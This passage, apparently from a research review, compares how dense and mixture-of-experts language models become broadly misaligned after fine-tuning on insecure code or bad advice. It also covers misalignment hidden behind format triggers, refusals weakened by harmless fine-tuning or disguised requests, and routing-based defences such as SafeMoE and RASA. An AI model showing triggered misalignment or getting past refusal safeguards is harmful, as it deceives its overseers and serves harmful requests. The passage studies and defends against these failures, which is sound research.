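Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment in all four models. But in Qwen3-235B, fine-tuning on secure code also halved coherence, so fine-tuning damaged that model whether or not the code was secure.

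DeepSeek-V3.1 did even worse. After training on either secure or insecure code, it answered most of the questions with code. Only 18 of the 240 answers from the model trained on insecure code could be scored for alignment. Coherence fell from 96.0 to 28.1 after training on secure code and to 7.4 after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente included DeepSeek-V3.1 as one of four models in an earlier workshop abstract, but they exclude it from the current version because the secure-code control degraded almost as badly.

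Something similar may have happened in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, which also left out completions that the judge classed as code. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 on the first seed, with a p-value of 0.205. Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so with 720 completions in each group the standard error would be at most about 0.26. The gap would then be at least five standard errors and the p-value far below 0.205, so the test must have used far fewer completions. If the same is true of DeepSeek-V3.1, its gap, the largest in the study, describes only the minority of answers that weren't code.

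The training settings could be the cause. Costa and Vicente trained the Qwen and DeepSeek models in batches of four examples for about 1,500 updates, compared with Schreiber and Goldstein's 40. With batches that small, each expert's adapter gets few tokens per update, so its gradient is noisy. The OpenAI models were fully fine-tuned through a different service, so comparing them with the Qwen models doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

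Costa and Vicente mainly study how fine-tuning affects role-play. They asked each model to answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters, ten times each. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme and less repeatable in all four models. The consistency measure fell by 75% on average, compared with 60% after secure code, and it changed in the same direction in the sparse models as in the OpenAI ones. They suggest that training on insecure code damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as pushing it towards a worse character.

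### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned, and their title refers to this finding. For each run that became misaligned, they looked for the last checkpoint where the insecure version wasn't significantly worse than the secure one. They then measured how much the model had already learned to write insecure code by that checkpoint.

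| Model | Seed | Last safe step, of 40 | Task learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the runs kept 93% of the task, and five of the seven kept at least 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the task after eight updates, or about 1,000 examples. For GPT-4o, where OpenAI provides no intermediate checkpoints, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task.

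A checkpoint counts as safe here if the difference isn't significant, but a real difference can go undetected when too few completions are scored. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each checkpoint using the same test they used to declare it safe, so a fresh set of questions would be a better check. Early stopping also did little for bad medical advice. Misalignment appeared, on average, after 39% of the fall in training loss, and no model reached 90% of the fall without it.

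In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules and found none that gave clearly better broad alignment at the same training loss. So an early checkpoint may look better aligned mainly because the model has learned less from the data, even if its score on the coding task has stopped rising.

Hostile system prompts can bring some of the misalignment back. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their two consistently misaligned models with prompts that told them, for example, to be evil or malicious. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure version and 74% for the fully trained one. Across three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43–48% of the time, compared with 21–27% for the secure version and 52–53% for the fully trained one.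 Early stopping seems to have prevented much of the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mostly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

### Clean results can be misleading

A sparse model that gives aligned answers to the usual test questions may still misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations in various proportions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When it was asked to format its answers as a Python string, 25% of them were misaligned.

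DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain things to a complete beginner. When the researchers trained the model on insecure code and then on harmless conversations, its answers to ordinary questions became less and less misaligned, but prompts in the coding format still produced misaligned answers after about 43,000 harmless examples.

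This weakens the evidence that the smaller sparse models are safe. Schreiber and Goldstein tested them on ordinary sentence openings that made no reference to code. Models that show a small gap on those prompts could still show a large one in a coding format.

### Could separate experts contain the damage?

The idea behind containment is that fine-tuning on code mostly changes the experts the router picks for code, while ordinary questions use other experts. Dense models don't have this separation.

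Routing measurements by ElKady and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues suggest the separation is only partial. Attention has no separation at all. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads most closely tied to misalignment were in the same positions in every fine-tuned version. If attention carries much of the effect, dividing the feed-forward layers won't contain it.

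Schreiber and Goldstein's results also don't fit a simple protective effect of sparsity, because models with about the same expert sparsity differed in misalignment. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B both use 8 of 128 experts per token, but the larger model showed consistent misalignment and the Instruct version of the smaller one showed none. DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b both use about 3% of their routed experts per token, but the average gap was 3.74 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.23 for gpt-oss-120b.

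Containment might still work in a weaker form. The router would send tokens from coding prompts to the experts that changed most, so a sparse model could be especially prone to misalignment that appears only in a coding format. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by recording which experts the model uses with and without the coding format, then zeroing the adapters on the code-heavy experts to see whether the misalignment goes away.

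### What else differed

Dense models vary so much among themselves that a difference between one dense and one sparse model means little. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. None of the eight is identified as a mixture of experts. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Qwen3-8B 0.236, Qwen3-32B 0.197 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. They found no clear relation between a model's size and its score.

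**Training data.** Llama-3.3-70B came second in that ranking but showed no effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, probably in large part because the datasets differed. Insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions across Domingues and colleagues' eight models, so a study that relies on it may miss a vulnerability that other data would reveal. Small details of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after very few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

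Domingues and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every model, while Costa and Vicente used a rate 20 times higher for insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein set the rate for each model with a scaling rule. Using the same rate for dense and sparse models isn't automatically fairer. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) warns that the best learning rate and batch size for fine-tuning can differ dramatically between the two.

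Schreiber and Goldstein put adapters on all attention and "MLP projection layers", which may or may not include the experts, depending on the software. Domingues and colleagues suspect a similar problem in Qwen3.8-27B, where 48 of the 64 layers replace ordinary attention with a different mechanism. Their adapters didn't reach that mechanism, which may be why the model hardly changed.

The more aligned a model was at the start, the more alignment it lost when fine-tuned on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But initial alignment didn't predict the gap between the versions fine-tuned on insecure and secure code (−0.15), so the greater loss seems to reflect sensitivity to any fine-tuning rather than a particular vulnerability to insecure code.

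### Three ways to match the models

A fair comparison of dense and sparse models requires a definition of "the same size", and there are three reasonable ones. The Qwen3 family is convenient because it includes both kinds of model from one developer and one generation.

| Matched on | Sparse model | Dense partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3B active) | Qwen3-4B |
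| Total parameters | Qwen3-30B-A3B (30.5B total) | Qwen3-32B |
| Ability | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B |

A dense and a sparse model with **equal active parameters** do about the same arithmetic per token. Comparing them shows what happens when a model gains many extra experts. However, the sparse model will usually be more capable, so if it becomes more misaligned, the cause could be its greater capability instead of its routing.

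**Equal total parameters** means the models need about the same memory. This is the right comparison for testing whether total size drives the effect, as Schreiber and Goldstein propose. In this comparison, the dense model does about ten times as much arithmetic per token and is usually stronger. If the sparse model becomes less misaligned, it may have learned less from the training.

**Equal ability** is the most useful match for someone who wants to know whether a published result on a dense model applies to a sparse model they might use instead. A rough rule of thumb estimates a sparse model's dense equivalent as √(total × active parameters). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is √(30.5 × 3.3), or about 10 billion, so the table gives the 8B and 14B models as candidates. The final choice should be based on benchmarks, though models that are equal on one measure can differ on another. The 2022 review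 describes sparse models that matched dense ones in pretraining but did worse on reasoning and better on knowledge after fine-tuning.

By the same rule, Qwen3-235B is equivalent to a dense model of about 72 billion parameters, so its closest match in size in Schreiber and Goldstein's study is Llama-3.1-70B. The average gap was 1.12 for Qwen and 1.53 for Llama. This doesn't indicate a large difference in either direction, though the models come from different families and only the Qwen model had been trained as an assistant.

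Comparing Qwen3-30B-A3B with all its dense partners is more informative than comparing it with any one of them. Suppose misalignment rises steadily from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-30B-A3B falls between them, size alone could explain its result, and its position on the curve shows what size of dense model it behaves like. If it shows less misalignment than the 4B model or more than the 32B model, neither its total nor its active parameter count can explain the result, and sparsity becomes a serious candidate.

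Comparing dense and sparse models only works if the dense models show emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct on insecure code and found gaps near zero for both, so the models may be equally resistant or the insecure code may be a weak trigger. Bad medical advice is a better choice of training data, with good medical advice as the control and test questions far from medicine.

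With two seeds per model, a difference of less than a point between two models could be chance. Across the 11 models with two results, the gap varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.53 points. At two seeds each, the difference between two models also has a standard error of about 0.53 points. Reducing that error to 0.25, so that a half-point difference is detectable, takes about nine seeds per model, each with both a harmful run and a control.

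Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each model and compare the models at checkpoints where they have learned the narrow task equally well. Comparing them after the same number of steps would favour the slower learner. Researchers should also report the share of answers that could be scored, the number of trainable parameters in the experts, and results for prompts that resemble the training data.

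## Do findings about refusals and model internals carry over?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Such fine-tuning can weaken refusals in sparse models too, and it changes how they route harmful requests. Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in dense models largely to one direction in the vectors that pass between layers. Refusal is harder to locate in a sparse model because it can depend on which experts run as well as on what they compute.

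### Do released sparse models refuse more often?

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested dense and sparse models on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

| Dense model | Harmful answers | Sparse model | Harmful answers | Total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.81% | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.40% | 4B and 30B |
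| Mistral-7B | 75.77% | Mixtral-8x7B | 34.58% | 7B and 47B |
| Phi3-4B | 18.35% | Phi-3.5-MoE | 9.70% | 4B and 42B |

The sparse model did better in every pair. But the models were tested as their developers released them, so the results don't show how fine-tuning on harmless data affects refusals. They also don't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the sparse models have roughly seven to ten times as many total parameters as their partners, and Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE also use nearly twice as many per token. The developers' safety training may also differ within a pair.

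The Qwen3 family allows closer comparisons. The table below gives the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI and two similar tests, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. (The rate for Qwen3-4B on HEx-PHI differs between versions of the paper.)

| Model | HEx-PHI, off | HarmBench, off | AgentHarm, off | HEx-PHI, on | HarmBench, on | AgentHarm, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
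| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 13.5 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (sparse) | 7.4 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 21.2 |

The sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B gave fewer harmful answers than the dense Qwen3-8B, which has roughly the same ability, on all three tests, with reasoning on or off. Its results were mixed against the dense Qwen3-32B, which has about the same total size. With reasoning off, the two models differed by less than one request on HEx-PHI and the dense model did better on the other two tests, but with reasoning on, the sparse model did better on all three. The sparse models' lead in the original pairs could therefore come largely from size.

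### Refusals after maths training

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned four pairs of models on maths with rank-32 LoRA and repeated the HEx-PHI test. One dataset was GSM8K with its ordinary solutions. In another, GPT-4o-mini had rewritten longer solutions to include lazy habits, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess. Neither dataset contained anything harmful. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful answers.

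| Pair | Ordinary solutions: dense | Sparse | Lazy solutions: dense | Sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.70 | −0.05 | +22.17 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, Phi-3.5-MoE | +5.75 | +0.67 | +21.27 | +5.73 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | +11.28 | +14.18 | +7.66 | +36.00 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMoE | +0.29 | −0.42 | +0.29 | +4.63 |

They conclude that sparse models are less vulnerable. On ordinary solutions, this is true of three pairs, but Mixtral worsened more than its dense partner. On lazy solutions, the sparse models worsened more than the dense ones, by an average of about 17 points compared with about 13. Mixtral's rate rose by 29 points even after GPT-4o-mini had removed the lazy habits from the solutions.

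The paper lists adapters on "Attention & MLP", but the experts in some of the sparse models may not have had any. Even so, Qwen3-30B-A3B's 21-point rise shows that its adapters could greatly weaken refusals, wherever they were placed.

The reasoning in the training data seems to affect the rate of harmful answers more than the maths questions themselves do. When Yan and colleagues trained models to copy text from the same kind of question without solving anything, the rate hardly changed.

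### Routing can drift while the router stays frozen

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. Their measure is the KL divergence between the router's probabilities $p$ in the original and fine-tuned models, at the last token of a request $x$:

$$d(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^{\text{orig}}(x) \,\Vert\, p^{\text{tuned}}(x)\right)$$

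Fine-tuning OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, led the models to give more harmful answers. Their routing of harmful requests also drifted further as training went on. Both effects were larger when the training data combined 5,000 ordinary examples with 500 harmful ones.

The adapters covered only attention, so the routers and experts kept their original weights. All the drift therefore came from changes in the vectors reaching the routers. Freezing the routers may still help, since Qiu and colleagues got their best safety results by training everything first and then freezing the router.

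Routing drift and harmful answers were strongly correlated, but both tend to increase during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The changes in attention could weaken refusals directly and alter the routing as a side effect. A better test would force the fine-tuned model to use the experts that the original model chose. Since the experts' weights haven't changed, a return of refusals would show that the routing mattered.

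### Holding the routing in place

Kim and colleagues built a defence, SafeMoE, that penalises this drift. It adds the following loss, averaged over 100 harmful requests and all the MoE layers:

$$L_{\text{route}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,\ell}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x) \,\Vert\, p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x)\right)$$

A temperature setting concentrates the penalty on the experts with the highest probabilities. The trainer records the original routing once, then fine-tunes as usual. By default, it applies the penalty in separate steps, once per pass through the data.

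The table gives the percentage of answers to JailbreakBench requests that Llama Guard 4 judged harmful. The first three models were trained on a summarisation dataset with 500 harmful examples mixed in, and the others on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
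| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

On the summarisation task, the penalty lowered the score by no more than a point, and on OLMoE it added about 2% to training time. The penalty also worked with full fine-tuning of OLMoE, where the share of harmful answers fell from 58% to 2%. Adding safe examples to the training data was much less effective: 46% of answers were still harmful on OLMoE and 25% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

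These are strong results, but the penalty may work by keeping the model's representation of harmful requests close to the original, rather than by keeping particular experts in use. With a frozen router, the penalty can preserve the router's probabilities only by preserving the vectors it receives, at least in the directions that affect its scores. Penalising changes in those vectors directly might work as well, and could be used on dense models too. All these tests use harmful training data, so they give only indirect evidence that the defence protects a model during harmless fine-tuning.

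### Which experts run, or what they compute?

Suppose one user asks how to store a toxic cleaning product safely, and another asks how to poison someone with it. Two simple accounts could explain how a sparse model refuses only the second request.

**Routing.** The router could send the harmful request to particular experts whose outputs lead to a refusal.

Two requests with different intents could go to the same experts that handle chemicals. Those experts would still produce different outputs, because attention has already added information about the user's intent to the token vectors.

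Refusal could depend on which experts the router selects, on what those experts compute, or on both. Researchers can test for the first by changing the routes while keeping all weights fixed and checking whether refusals change, and for the second by changing the experts' weights while keeping the routes fixed.

Several studies support the routing account by identifying experts that run more often on harmful requests and influence whether the model refuses. But *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that refusal is unevenly distributed across a model's components, and that routing statistics don't reliably show which experts are responsible for it.

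### Safety training that changes the routes

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much safety training relies on routing. They trained OLMoE, updating all its parameters, to refuse harmful requests that had previously got past its safeguards in disguised form. They then ran the trained model on each prompt with the experts that the original model had chosen. The table gives the share of harmless responses for three kinds of disguise, and includes RASA, their own training method.

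| Disguise | Original model | Full training | Full training, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Full training appeared to work almost perfectly, but restoring the original routing removed between 51% and 73% of the gain. Training had partly repaired the weak experts, but much of the improvement came from routing harmful requests to other experts, which Liang and colleagues call an alignment shortcut.

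A model can refuse harmful requests by routing them away from unrepaired experts, and this works as long as the routing stays the same. Later fine-tuning or unfamiliar wording could send a harmful request back to one of those experts. In a stress test of this weakness, 60% of attempts succeeded against the fully trained model and 12% against the RASA model.

The route-restoring experiment probably overstates the difference between the two methods. Full training had moved the routing distribution five to nine times as far from the original as RASA had, so restoring the old routes disrupted the fully trained model much more. Some of that model's losses could come from combining new weights with routes they were not trained to use. A useful control would change the RASA model's routes by a similar amount.

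### Repairing the experts

RASA starts with pairs of requests that have the same harmful intent. The model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one. RASA then selects about 10–15% of the experts in each layer for repair, choosing from those that run more often on the disguised versions.

Training then alternates between two steps. The first step freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse. Freezing the router prevents training from reducing the loss by routing tokens away from the weak experts. The second step freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised requests more like the plain ones.

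After training on all three disguises, OLMoE gave harmless responses 98–100% of the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 100%, up from 4–9%. On a separate set of harmful intents, OLMoE scored 87–99%. Scores on general benchmarks did not decline systematically.

The gains have limits. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 24% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 5%, although full training raised this rate to 50–97%. Training Qwen on one disguise often gave little protection against the others. After training on disguise C alone, it scored 0.00 on A and 0.06 on B. About half of adaptive attacks over several turns still succeeded against a version of RASA adapted for conversations. Liang and colleagues tested models of up to 47 billion parameters, much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

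They also tested whether the selected experts caused the improvement. Restoring those experts' original weights reduced the share of harmless responses from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced it only to 0.92. This comparison is weak because RASA had never changed most of the random experts, so there was little to restore. Copying the repaired experts into the original model, with its original router, is a more informative test, and it raised the share from 0.10 to 0.74.

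RASA therefore shows that experts can learn to refuse with little change in routing, and the results of full training show that a model can also rely heavily on its routes. The two accounts of refusal are compatible, and how much the experts and the routing each contribute seems to depend on how developers trained the model.

The evidence doesn't point to one part of the network either. In OLMoE, 86–96% of the experts that RASA selected were in the first four of 16 layers. When Liang and colleagues averaged the same measure over all batches before selecting experts, the selection was spread almost evenly across the layers. Kim and colleagues found the largest routing drift in OLMoE's upper layers, and protecting only the upper half worked about as well as protecting every layer. These studies measure different things, but together they're a good reason to test any choice to train or protect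 only a few layers.

### What routers respond to

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that experts usually respond to many unrelated things, so the term "safety expert" can mislead by suggesting that an expert has one job. One expert responded both to instructions used in C and C++ programs and to herbs and spices.

They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They then sorted the features from all the experts into about 50 groups by meaning.

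If each expert had one subject, its 20 features should fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in the deepest layer tested in each. An expert's features therefore share some themes but not a single subject. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert, which may split up features that several experts share and make each expert look more varied.

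Lasy and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this mixture. Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute, because it spreads a document's tokens across many experts and so prevents any expert from specialising in that document's subject.

Their findings are compatible with some experts affecting refusal. Such an expert probably has many other roles, so changing or removing it could also affect unrelated abilities. An expert that runs often on harmful requests may also be responding to their subject or style. Comparing harmful and harmless requests with the same subject and style would help to distinguish this from a response to harmfulness.

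Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced Qwen3-30B-A3B to use chosen experts by raising their router scores. When they sent a colon in Python code to the experts normally used for colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. Religious words were about seven times as likely when tokens were sent to experts associated with religion as when they were sent to random experts, but the model still rarely wrote about religion.

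Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reinforce themselves, since one digit makes another more likely. Changing the routing for only the first four generated tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. They didn't test refusals, but these might behave the same way, because an answer that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal. If so, a brief change in routing could have a large effect on refusals even if it had little effect on the topic.

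Forced routing can also exaggerate an expert's normal role. In these experiments, the chosen expert's gate weight rose to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert. The effect on religious words disappeared when the weight was set to 0.125, an equal share among eight experts.

### Which interpretability tools transfer?

Tools that analyze the vectors passing between layers, such as sparse autoencoders and probes, should transfer most easily, because every token has these vectors in both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Probes are simple classifiers that detect information in a vector, such as harmful intent.

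*RouterInterp* supports this for autoencoders. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples of text where a feature was active, some where the router chose a given expert and some where it didn't, and asked it to describe when the router chooses that expert. A second language model used the description to predict when the router would choose the expert on new text. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

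| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Text where the expert has most effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Always predicting that the expert is in use would score 0.26. The features are clearly useful, but their written descriptions are still rough. On gpt-oss-20b, slightly more than half of the positive predictions were wrong. Predicting routing directly from the features gave an F1 of 0.73, so the descriptions lose a good deal of information.

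The results also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors least accurately, predictions from individual neurons were better than those from its features. A weak result on a new sparse model may therefore reflect a poor autoencoder rather than meaningless routing.

Tools for studying individual feed-forward neurons need more adaptation. Yan and colleagues developed a measure of how strongly maths training interferes with neurons involved in safety, but they report results only for the four dense models. In a sparse model, a neuron contributes only when the router selects its expert. If an expert runs on 20% of harmful prompts and one of its neurons has an average activation of 0.5 when it does, the neuron's average across all harmful prompts is 0.10, counting zero when the expert doesn't run. After fine-tuning, that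 average could fall to 0.05 because the expert runs half as often or because the neuron responds half as strongly. Only the second is a change in the expert's behaviour, so studies of sparse models should separately report how often each expert runs and how its neurons respond when it does.
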